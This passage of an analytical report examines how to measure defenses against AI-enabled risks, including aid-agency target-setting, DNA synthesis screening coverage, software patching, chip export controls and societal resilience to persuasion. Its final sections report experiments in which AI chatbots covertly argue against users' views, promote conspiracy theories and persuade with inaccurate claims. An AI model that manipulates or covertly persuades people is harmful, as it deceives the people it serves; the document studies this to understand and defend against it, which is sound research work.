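Some of Natsios's own examples suggest that measurement can help the work he wants to protect. While he ran USAID, it commissioned researchers to compare its spending on democracy programs from 1985 to 2005 with two long-running ratings of how democratic countries are. They found that the programs had a significant positive effect, some of which appeared only years after the money was spent. In 2001, USAID staff told him that a new network of health clinics in Afghanistan would take at least six or seven years to show results. By 2008, the death rate of children under five had fallen by 26 percent since the end of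 Taliban rule. Annual targets would have missed much of this, but measurements over longer periods picked it up. Natsios also praises the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto, whose research on property rights for the poor USAID funded for decades, but admits that field evaluations did not find all the effects de Soto had predicted.

A more systematic test comes from Honig (2019), *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, which covers more than 9,000 aid projects that nine agencies carried out in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. Honig's theory is that when politicians may cut an agency's funds, the agency needs figures to show them, so its managers set targets and control field staff tightly. On this account, the staff then concentrate on the targets and make less use of knowledge that only they have.

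Honig imagines a project to train young people, run jointly with a country's sports minister. A year in, the minister falls out with the prime minister and looks likely to lose his job. A well-informed field officer would quietly bring senior civil servants into the project so that it could survive his dismissal. She couldn't prove to headquarters that this was necessary, and an agency that required proof would lose the project. Such surprises are more common in unstable countries, so tight control from headquarters should do more damage there.

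To test this, Honig scored each agency's autonomy using surveys of how donors behave, and took each country's instability from an existing index. The agencies' own staff or outside evaluators had rated each project's success, and he converted their ratings to a six-point scale. Ratings from different agencies aren't comparable, because one agency's 4 may be another's 3, so he compared how much each agency's ratings fell as countries became less stable. Ratings fell for every agency, but much more steeply for those with little autonomy. For the least autonomous agency, the predicted rating was more than half a point lower in a country as unstable as Nigeria than in one as stable as Armenia. An earlier version of the study, the Center for Global Development's *Penny Wise, Pound Foolish*, used more than 14,000 projects and found that the benefits of autonomy also depended on the kind of project.

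This is better evidence than Natsios's recollections, but it has limits. It covers only nine agencies, which may differ in other ways that matter in unstable countries. Because of the way Honig compares ratings, the study can't show whether autonomous agencies do better on average. It also doesn't measure targets directly. Its score combines the agency's political insecurity with its willingness to hand over control, and targets are only part of what tight control involves.

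Honig thinks tight control works well in some cases. It prevents fraud and favoritism, and it suits work like baking a cake, where following the recipe gives the best result. Checking DNA orders is fairly close to this, since every supplier should catch the same dangerous sequences. Defending people against manipulation is more like the youth project. A ministry that rewarded schools for teaching pupils to spot badly edited photographs would have been paying for an outdated skill once AI could generate convincing ones. So rigid targets may well do more harm in resilience work than in screening, although screeners also have to change their methods when attackers do.

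### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

Politicians need credit for what they do, which gives them another reason to care about what people can see. A flood victim who gets a check knows whom to thank, but people behind a new levee may never find out that it saved their homes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examined whether American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief and on prevention.

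They collected data on nearly every US county for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, about 15,600 observations. For each one, they compared the vote for the president's party with federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness in the previous three years. Their method accounts for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points in a county, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

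Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that, on average, a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage over the next four years and about $15 in the long run. The next project might prevent less if the government had already paid for the most urgent ones. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

The study offers little evidence that voters ignore prevention because they cannot see it. If visibility were the reason, the biggest preparedness projects might have won some votes, but they did not. Projects that a president both started and finished within one term did no better, so confusion about who deserved the credit is also an unlikely cause. Who received the money did matter. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops. Relief for whole communities,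 which paid for things like clearing debris, won none, although people almost certainly noticed that the debris was gone. Preparedness money won no detectable votes even when it went to individuals, but only 0.4 percent of it did, so that estimate is very imprecise. Healy and Malhotra also had no data on news coverage, which may matter more than a project's size.

Other evidence suggests that people need to understand what prevention does for them. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study in the journal *Political Behavior*, in which people seemed to oppose preparedness spending because they lacked information about its advantages over relief, not because they lacked personal experience with disasters. A very large disaster can still change opinion for a while. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 64 percent of California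 voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for their own flood defenses. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding the city. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named flood protection as their main concern.

Governments do sometimes spend heavily on prevention. Healy and Malhotra mention airport security, which expanded greatly after the September 11, 2001 attacks, and suggest that politicians may have overspent on it because passengers see it every time they fly.

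These findings apply only partly to AI. DNA screening, software patches and media literacy lessons are all forms of preparedness, so if voters treat them like levees, governments will favor cleanup after an attack over all three. The findings give little indication of how a government will divide money among the three. The defenses voters notice may also not be the ones officials can measure. A supplier's screening software produces exact figures that almost no voter will see, while a media literacy campaign with television advertisements and school visits would be familiar to millions even if nobody could measure its effect. Politicians seeking credit could therefore just as easily favor the hard-to-measure defenses as the countable ones.

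### When early results hold people back

Scientists looking for the genetic cause of a disease would gain most by finding it, but they can still get stuck near the first promising result. Hoelzemann and colleagues compare two rare diseases that had received about the same number of publications. People with Tangier disease have extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1, and for years much of the work focused on that gene. The real cause was a different gene, ABCA1, which scientists identified only in 1999. For Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, the early candidates looked poor, so researchers kept searching widely and found the responsible gene in 1991.

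The wider data show the same pattern as these two cases, which prove little on their own. After researchers found a moderately promising gene for a disease, the number of new genes they examined each year fell by about 24 percent of the average. The size of the effect on later breakthroughs is less certain. The main estimate is that such a find makes a later breakthrough 16 percentage points less likely and delays it by 2.8 years, but a plain comparison of similar diseases gives 11 points and 1.7 years. Some diseases may also have no single important gene to find, so Hoelzemann and colleagues looked separately at diseases for which scientists did eventually find one. The delay remained, but exploration fell only in the years just after the first find, not over the period as a whole.

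Their experiment removes that doubt, because they decided where the prizes were. In it, 180 people played 720 rounds of a game about finding gems hidden behind five mountains. When everyone knew from the start where a medium-value gem was, the share of the remaining mountains that groups explored was 39 percentage points lower. The effect depended on how many players could collect the same gem. When five could, groups explored less and lost money as a result. When only three could, groups still explored less but didn't lose money by it, and when only one could, the effect disappeared. Among diseases, too, the early find did measurable harm only where few scientists were working, not where many were competing.

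In this study, data alone did not keep people on a poor option. The researchers working on Gardner syndrome had data too, but it was discouraging, so they moved on. The danger for AI defenses may therefore be greatest when a countable program has moderately good results, enough to justify another grant but not enough to solve the problem. A funder who moves from DNA screening to school lessons would also find it much harder to tell whether the move was right. By contrast, the geneticists knew in 1999 that ABCA1 was the answer, and the players saw the gems behind the chosen mountains once everyone had picked.

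## What counts of screened orders, patched flaws and licensed chips show

A DNA supplier can report how many orders it screened in a year, a software company how many flaws it patched, and an export office how many licenses it issued. These figures measure output and leave out things that matter to an attacker. The omissions are clearest in DNA screening, because suppliers can take a monthly test and investigators sometimes place trial orders.

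### What a DNA supplier checks

A supplier that screens properly checks both the order and the buyer. Sequence screening compares the ordered DNA with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Vaccine researchers need such sequences too, so customer screening is meant to tell them from attackers. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* describes forms that IBBIS, a biosecurity organization in Geneva, has developed for this. Suppliers use one form to establish who each new customer is and whether other parties are involved in the purchase. They use a second, for orders that contain a sequence of concern, to collect information showing that the customer is legitimate and has a legitimate use for the DNA.

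Some suppliers also keep records of what they sold and to whom. In GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), life scientists, technologists and former White House officials ask American lawmakers to require both screening and recordkeeping. They argue that records would let investigators trace a threat that got past screening, and that buyers who know this are less likely to misuse DNA.

A yearly total of screened orders shows none of this. The number of flagged orders is more informative but still hard to interpret. In June 2026 IFP pointed out that no government had set a detailed standard for which sequences to flag, so suppliers used different databases. A supplier that flags twice as many orders as its rival may have more suspicious customers or just a longer list of sequences to flag. Most flags are also likely to be false alarms. If a supplier receives 100,000 harmless orders and one dangerous one,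 and its software wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, staff will have to review about 1,000 flagged orders, of which at most one is dangerous.

Suppliers have long lacked a common list of dangerous sequences. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, people who commented on the first American guidance in 2010 asked the health department for such a database, but the department declined because it thought nobody could yet build one that suppliers could apply consistently. Under the new American policy, NIST will maintain a list, which should make figures from different suppliers easier to compare.

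### NIST's monthly test

NIST has offered suppliers a monthly test of sequence screening since August 2025. According to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, each test contains 1,000 sequences. The supplier should flag the 200 known positives and let through the 200 known negatives. The other 600 are ungraded. The supplier marks every sequence "flag" or "no flag" and sends the answers to one of three partner organizations for scoring. NIST receives the results without names.

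The score has two parts. Sensitivity is the share of the 200 dangerous sequences that the supplier flags, and accuracy is the share of all 400 graded sequences that it labels correctly. In July 2026 the median sensitivity was 0.9675 and the median accuracy was 0.9788. A supplier with exactly those scores would miss six or seven dangerous sequences and wrongly flag about two harmless ones.

To pass, a supplier needs a sensitivity above 0.95 and an accuracy above 0.75. The accuracy requirement is lenient. A supplier that caught 191 of the dangerous sequences could wrongly flag 90 of the 200 harmless ones and still pass. That is defensible if a missed threat is far worse than a false alarm, but false alarms take up staff time, and IFP names the cost of following up on customers as one reason some suppliers don't screen.

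These are good results for the software, but the suppliers that took the test probably care more about screening than those that didn't. A median also reveals little about the weakest of those tested. The test doesn't cover customer screening or what staff do after the software flags an order. NIST also keeps removing sequences from the test that turn out not to be dangerous, so a slightly better score in one month may only mean that the test was easier. NIST built its original benchmark from sequences 200 letters long and is still working on a revised version that goes down to 50 letters, the length at which the new American policy begins to require screening.

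Trial orders come closer to what an attacker would face. In June 2025 NIST ordered DNA containing short viral sequences that laboratories use to detect mpox and smallpox. The first supplier noticed the smallpox sequence and asked NIST to complete further customer checks. NIST then placed the same order with other suppliers. Suppliers followed up in some way on nine of twelve orders before providing the DNA, and filled the other three without any follow-up.

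Those three were not necessarily failures. The supplier may not have screened for dangerous sequences, but it may instead have judged the sequences safe or recognized that NIST was a legitimate customer. The Sentinel Bio staff who wrote IFP's guide ran a harder test of customer screening by having an Ebola fragment shipped to a shared office. Twelve orders is also a very small sample. Even if NIST had picked the suppliers at random, the true share of such orders that lead to follow-up could plausibly be from about 43 to 95 percent.

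### How much coverage is enough

A sensitivity of 97 percent applies only to orders that suppliers screen. If half of all suppliers screen and dangerous orders are spread evenly across all suppliers, screening catches at most 48.5 percent of the dangerous orders (0.50 × 0.97). If a quarter of the buyers placing those orders knew of a supplier that didn't screen and went there instead, the figure would drop to about 36 percent, and if all of them did, it would drop to zero.

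Nobody knows how much nucleic acid synthesis is screened. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. They also cite interviews in 15 African countries, where researchers said the suppliers they used did little or no screening, largely because few of those countries have clear rules.

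The figure of 69 is a minimum, since a company can screen without advertising it. It also counts small and large companies equally. According to the open letter in GEN, many of the largest suppliers already screen, so the share of orders screened is probably much higher than the share of companies that screen. But the share of orders can overstate protection, because even if companies with 95 percent of the market screen, a determined attacker may still find a supplier among the rest.

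IFP estimates that roughly 80 percent of suppliers must screen orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. The figure comes from a model IFP developed with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande. The model follows an attacker through a series of steps, each with its own probability. The attacker may give up, or the police may stop him, before he orders anything. Otherwise he may find a supplier that doesn't screen, either deliberately or by chance, or pick one whose screening fails. If a supplier catches the order, it may report him. If nobody stops him, he can try again.

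A much simpler version shows why partial coverage does so little. Let c be coverage and s sensitivity. Let r be the chance that a buyer whose order is caught gives up or gets arrested instead of ordering again from another supplier, which he picks at random. The chance that screening eventually stops him is:

Chance of stopping the buyer = (c × s × r) / (1 − c × s × (1 − r))

The top line is the chance that a supplier catches his first order and this stops him from ordering again. The bottom line accounts for further attempts. The table uses a sensitivity of 0.97 and assumes r is 0.5.

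| Coverage | Chance of catching one order | Chance of stopping the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 19% | 11% |
| 50% | 48.5% | 32% |
| 80% | 78% | 63% |
| 90% | 87% | 77% |

Raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent adds about 6 percentage points to the chance of stopping him, while raising it from 80 to 90 percent adds about 14. The pattern is similar in IFP's fuller model, with little benefit until coverage passes 50 or 60 percent.

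The chance of stopping a buyer also depends heavily on what happens after a supplier catches an order. At 80 percent coverage, lowering r from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts that chance from 63 to 26 percent. If r were zero, screening would only delay him. A supplier that quietly cancels a suspicious order therefore protects the public much less than one that reports it, although both would count the order as caught. Monrad and colleagues want better ways to report suspicious orders to the police, which they consider an increasingly important complement to refusing them.

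IFP calls the 80 percent figure "more of a target than a threshold" and says that 75 percent would already be much better than 30. The probabilities in its model have to be judgments, because there are no known attacks to estimate them from. To show that partial coverage can work, IFP points to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even with fewer than 2 percent of cars equipped, because thieves couldn't tell which cars had it. But in IFP's own model, even 20 percent coverage has almost no effect in DNA screening. A likely reason for the difference is that a thief who steals a LoJack car leads the police to himself, while a buyer may lose only the order if a supplier declines it.

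### What American law requires

No American law requires every supplier to screen orders, and the new White House policy reaches suppliers only through their federally funded customers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says the government previously relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances. To sell to federally funded customers, suppliers must now send their orders to a screener that NIST has verified, check who their customers are, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years. NTI adds that a recipient can lose its funding immediately over a violation and be barred from federal money for up to five years.

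The policy may reach further than its wording suggests. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* cites a 2015 J. Craig Venter Institute report, which found that federal grantees and contractors made up a very large share of American buyers of double-stranded DNA, so a rule for them would give suppliers a strong incentive to screen. IFP knows of a German supplier that began using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. But only about a quarter of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in the United States, and a third are in China. NTI notes that suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Two bills that could close this gap, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, had not become law as of mid-November 2026.

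The policy also creates a public list of approved suppliers, which honest buyers will need. IFP had warned against publishing such lists because they tell attackers which suppliers to avoid, and its 80 percent estimate assumes attackers don't know which suppliers screen orders. Some uncertainty will remain, since a supplier that isn't on the federal list may still screen. Even so, the policy could increase screening coverage while reducing the protection each percentage point of coverage provides.

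王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who considers the policy's move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but is unsure whether NIST will get the money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thinks screening is necessary but worries that the policy leaves open other routes to a dangerous pathogen. She would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

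A better measure of risk would be the share of trial buyers with no legitimate purpose who manage to obtain a dangerous sequence. Investigators would have to repeat the purchases regularly, with a representative sample of suppliers in many countries, and publish only the overall result so that attackers learned nothing about particular companies. This figure would reflect coverage, sequence screening and customer screening together. It would still leave out attackers whom screening deterred and those who switched to another route, such as obtaining a live pathogen, which IFP considers a comparably important chokepoint. Economists can try to estimate the outcome itself. IFP cites an estimate that compulsory screening in Britain would bring £3.50 in benefits from pandemic prevention for every £1 spent. But any such estimate depends on how likely a pandemic from synthetic DNA is, which can't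 be determined by counting orders.

### Flaws found, patched and fixed on real machines

Finding a software flaw makes no one safer until someone confirms that it is real, the finder discloses it to the software's maker, the maker releases a patch, and users install it. The early stages produce the largest numbers. The bottleneck that Anthropic reported in Project Glasswing shows how the gap between flaws found and patches installed can widen even while everyone works harder.

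Suppose an AI system reports 1,000 flaws, of which 900 are real. Software companies patch 300 of them within three months, and 60 percent of the affected machines install each patch. If all the flaws affect the same number of machines, only a fifth of the exposure is gone (300 × 0.6 = 180, out of 900), though a press release could truthfully mention 1,000 flaws found or 300 patched.

The last stage, installing the patch, can matter more than all the others. In March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, a tool for building websites, released a patch for a serious flaw. The credit bureau Equifax failed to install it on one of its systems, and from May attackers used the flaw to steal personal data on about 147 million people. A count of patched flaws would still include this one as a success. Announcing a patch can also increase the danger for those who don't install it, because attackers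 can learn about the flaw from the announcement.

A rising patch count is also ambiguous. A company that patched 200 flaws last year and 600 this year may have cleaned up the same code more thoroughly, or it may have released a lot of new code with more flaws in it. To tell which, we need to estimate how many flaws remain, and we can do this with a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Two teams search the same program separately. If the first finds 60 flaws, the second finds 50, and 30 are on both lists, then the second team found half of the flaws on the first team's list. It probably found about half of all the flaws, so there are about 100 in total, of which about 20 are still unknown. If only 5 were on both lists, the estimate would be 600 flaws, with nearly 500 still unknown. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice both teams find the easy ones,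 especially if they use the same AI model, so the estimate is usually too low.

Counts of flaws that attackers are using come closer to measuring harm. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, has published a catalog of these flaws since 2021, when it also ordered civilian federal agencies to fix each one by a deadline. Auditors can therefore see which agencies are late. CISA added about 245 flaws to the catalog in 2025, compared with fewer than 190 in 2024. Google's *Hello 0-Days, My Old Friend* (2025) counts 75 flaws that attackers exploited in 2024 before a patch was available, down from 98 in 2023. Neither trend shows clearly whether the world became safer, because both counts depend on somebody noticing the attacks. They can rise when detection improves and fall when attackers get better at hiding.

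Patches can also cause damage, which a count of patched flaws leaves out. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that organizations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and that the American director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the agency's outage. The evidence that patching caused the other outages is weaker. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected, and Microsoft said that its own did not stem from AI.

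Two figures would be more useful to a hospital or bank than the number of patches: how many days its important machines stay open to flaws that attackers are known to use, and how many hours it loses to faulty or rushed updates.

### Licensed chips and denied computing power

An export license permits a sale, so the number of licenses issued shows how much the government let through, and it may rise because the rules have loosened. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and began reviewing applications case by case. If more licenses followed, the licensing office would look more productive even though the barrier to exports had weakened.

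Counting refusals doesn't solve the problem. A company that expects a refusal may never apply, so a very strict rule could produce almost no refusals. What matters is a comparison:

Computing power denied = what a country would have had without the rule − what it has with the rule

Suppose a country's companies would have bought a million chips without restrictions. With restrictions, they buy 300,000 under license, get 150,000 from smugglers, rent the equivalent of 100,000 in foreign data centers and buy the equivalent of 200,000 from domestic manufacturers. That totals 750,000, so the restrictions have denied them a quarter of what they wanted. If licensed sales then fell by 100,000 chips and smuggling rose by the same amount, the licensing figures would make the restrictions look much stricter, but the country would have as much computing power as before.

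Every number in that example except the licensed sales is hard to find out. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on indirect evidence such as press reports. Seizures don't narrow it much, since the number seized may rise because customs officers search better or because there are more chips to find. The effect on domestic manufacturing is even harder to estimate, because a restriction that denies a country chips this year may also give its own chipmakers customers and money they would not otherwise have had.

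Inspectors could estimate how many licensed chips go astray by checking a random sample. If 8 out of 100 were not where the license said they should be, the rate would be roughly 8 percent, give or take about five points. This would measure compliance with licenses, but it would not include chips that smugglers bought in countries where no license was needed. Even an exact figure for the computing power denied to buyers would not show how much risk had fallen, because they might have used it to train a dangerous model or to analyze medical scans.

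### Tests that led to repairs

People who favor countable defenses can accept these criticisms and still have a good reply. Outsiders can audit figures even when they are incomplete, and tests of DNA screening have already led to fixes.

Microsoft researchers used computer simulations to test whether screening software would recognize hazardous proteins after AI design tools had altered them. They found that the software might miss most of the altered versions of one toxin. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, they then spent ten months working quietly with partners from several sectors on a patch, which went to DNA suppliers around the world. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that the patched tools detected an average of 97 percent of the altered sequences that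 computer predictions rated as more likely to work. This is a separate measurement from NIST's, which covers how suppliers do on the standard monthly test.

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then gave four of the repaired tools a harder task. Two did well without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two improved on the originals. Several of the researchers work for companies that make or use such tools, so they had an interest in a reassuring result, but they also published the failures that prompted the repairs.

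The good scores may not last. These tools look for similarity to known dangerous sequences, so they would fail if AI could design working proteins whose sequences barely resemble those. Wittmann and colleagues think that current design tools largely can't do this. Laboratory work by NIST and its partners supports this view. When they made AI-designed versions of harmless proteins, some had the right predicted structure but did not keep their function. As design tools improve, the same screening software could keep its score on an old test while protecting people less, so the tests have to change too.

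Other chokepoint defenses can also be checked, to varying degrees. A security team can retest a patch within hours. An export office can inspect the chips it licensed, but it can't observe how much computing power the other country would have had without the export rule.

Repairs also tend to go to the part that the test covers. Microsoft's patch improved screening only at suppliers that use such software. If half of all suppliers screen, their software catches 80 percent of the dangerous orders they receive, and those orders are spread evenly across all suppliers, then 40 percent of dangerous orders are caught. Improving the software to catch 97 percent would raise the total to 48.5 percent, whereas getting 80 percent of suppliers to screen with the old software would raise it to 64 percent. IFP says that people are drawn to screening's interesting technical problems, but that getting more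 suppliers to screen is more urgent. It also wants someone to secure benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, before they become common. As far as Monrad and colleagues could tell in November 2026, nobody in the world was working on that full-time.

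## What resilience to persuasion means and why it has no agreed measure

Investigators can test DNA screening by placing trial orders, but there is no comparable test of a country's resilience to persuasion. This is partly because the term covers several abilities, and a country can have one without the others.

### Resisting, absorbing, recovering and adapting

In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues divide resilience into four parts. A society resists a shock by making it less likely or less severe in advance, absorbs it by keeping essential functions going, recovers by returning to normal, and adapts by changing so that the next shock does less harm. If a forged recording claimed that polling stations had moved, an observer could look for each part separately.

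| Part | What an observer could record |
|---|---|
| Resist | The share of listeners who believe the recording when they first hear it |
| Absorb | The share of voters who still reach the right polling station while it circulates |
| Recover | The share of believers who change their minds within a day of a correction |
| Adapt | How many fewer people a similar forgery fools at the next election |

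Experiments have shown resistance and recovery on a small scale. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people discussed one of 60 British policy proposals with a chatbot. Disclosing that the chatbot was trying to persuade them weakened its effect on all 60, while a simple label made little difference. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. Absorption and adaptation are harder to study this way because they involve election offices and newsrooms, and adaptation also involves at least two attacks.

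Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on whether most resilience measures work against AI. These measures include DNA screening and cyberdefense, so the lack of evidence isn't limited to persuasion, although they consider some cybersecurity procedures relatively mature. On manipulation, they found limited evidence that teaching people about AI protects them. Labeling content as AI-generated had not proved effective, and people who knew a lot about AI were just as likely to be deceived as others. Researchers also didn't know whether AI was as good at spreading false beliefs as true ones. Costello and colleagues have since partly answered this question in experiments with 3,996 Americans. They found that AI was not consistently better at promoting true beliefs than false ones, but that instructing a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

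### Skilled individuals and resilient societies

Most of this research measures individuals, but people rarely decide what to believe on their own. Marchal, Chan and colleagues point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) that nobody has time to master every subject, so everyone depends on scientists, journalists and other experts.

Suppose the same false stories reach two countries. In the first, people have average skill at spotting them, and 40 percent believe a typical story at first. The country's newsrooms, courts and scientists expose nine out of ten such stories, and three-quarters of believers accept the correction, so on average 13 percent of people go on believing a story (0.40 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.75)). In the second country, people are skilled skeptics and only 20 percent believe a story at first, but they trust nobody else, so all 20 percent go on believing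 it. A test of individual skill would rank the second country higher, though more of its people end up deceived.

The first country's advantage lasts only as long as its institutions deserve people's trust. If an attacker took over the main news agency, people would believe its false reports for the same reason they believed its earlier corrections.

A society can also get worse at finding the truth while each person in it gets better. Suppose 101 people vote on a factual question, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, because individual mistakes mostly cancel out. Now suppose they all ask the same AI system, which is right 80 percent of the time, and vote for its answer. Each person is more accurate than before, but the majority is right only 80 percent of the time, because they all make the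 same mistakes. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) address this collective capacity to form accurate beliefs in *AI Epistemic Risks*, and argue that feedback between people and AI systems is already making ideas more uniform.

### Why resistance is not the goal

*Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which talking with an AI model that offered facts and counterarguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 11.6 points. When the model could not use facts, the reduction was 3.8 points. Teaching people to ignore chatbots would have protected them from manipulation, but it would also have prevented these corrections.

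A better goal is discernment, the ability to tell true or sound claims from false or manipulative ones. Suppose that pupils accept 80 percent of true claims and 40 percent of false ones before a media literacy course, and 60 percent and 20 percent afterward. The organizers could truthfully report that belief in falsehoods has halved, even though the pupils now also reject twice as many true claims.

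Signal detection theory separates discernment from suspicion. It assumes that each claim seems more or less plausible to the reader. True claims seem more plausible on average, but some false claims seem more plausible than some true ones. In the standard version, the apparent plausibility of true and false claims follows two bell curves of equal width. The reader accepts every claim whose apparent plausibility is above a certain threshold.

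The distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). The larger it is, the better the reader can tell true from false. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the two centers. It is negative for a trusting reader and positive for a suspicious one. If H is the share of true claims the reader accepts and F the share of false claims:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

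c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.80) is 0.84, because 80 percent of the curve lies below a point 0.84 standard deviations above its center.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted (H) | 80% | 60% |
| False claims accepted (F) | 40% | 20% |
| z(H) | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| z(F) | −0.25 | −0.84 |
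| Discernment (d′) | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.29 | 0.29 |

The pupils have become more suspicious but no better at telling true claims from false ones. If they had still accepted 80 percent of the true claims but only 20 percent of the false ones, d′ would have risen to 1.68.

More suspicion may still be useful, depending on what people read. If nine out of ten claims are true, the course reduces the share they judge correctly from 78 to 62 percent, but if nine out of ten are false, as in a folder of scam emails, it raises the share from 62 to 78 percent. On a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, they would score 70 percent before and after the course. The choice of claims also affects d′ itself, since almost anyone can score well if the false claims are absurd.

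It is often unclear which kind of change a real program has produced. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a short warning that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a model then tried to change people's views on housing or another political topic. The warning cut the change in opinion by about half. It did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI in general, which suggests that it did more than make people distrust everything a chatbot wrote.

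But the topics had reasonable arguments on both sides, so researchers could not tell whether people were rejecting bad arguments in particular or arguments in general. Orchinik and Rand say that future work should also look at beneficial persuasion. Researchers could give the same warning before a factual conversation about a conspiracy theory. If belief in the theory then fell by 6 points instead of 12, the warning would also be making people resist good evidence.

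### What persuasion experiments measure

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, covering four experiments, 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

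| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Many returned after practicing against the AI that had beaten them but still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did.

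The AI seems to have won by saying more. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when it was slowed down. Groups of persuaders that made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

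In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

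*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that came closer to ordinary use. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

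These results don't establish that people are very resilient to covert persuasion and very vulnerable to open argument. The covert chatbot could argue only when the topic came up, so its small effect may partly reflect a lack of opportunities to persuade. The 21-point effect of open argument applies only to people who had the conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. If 2 percent of a country's adults would agree to an openly persuasive conversation, an effect of 21 points would move national opinion by about 0.4 points. A covert campaign that moved opinion by 1 point among half of all adults would have a similar national effect, 0.5 points.

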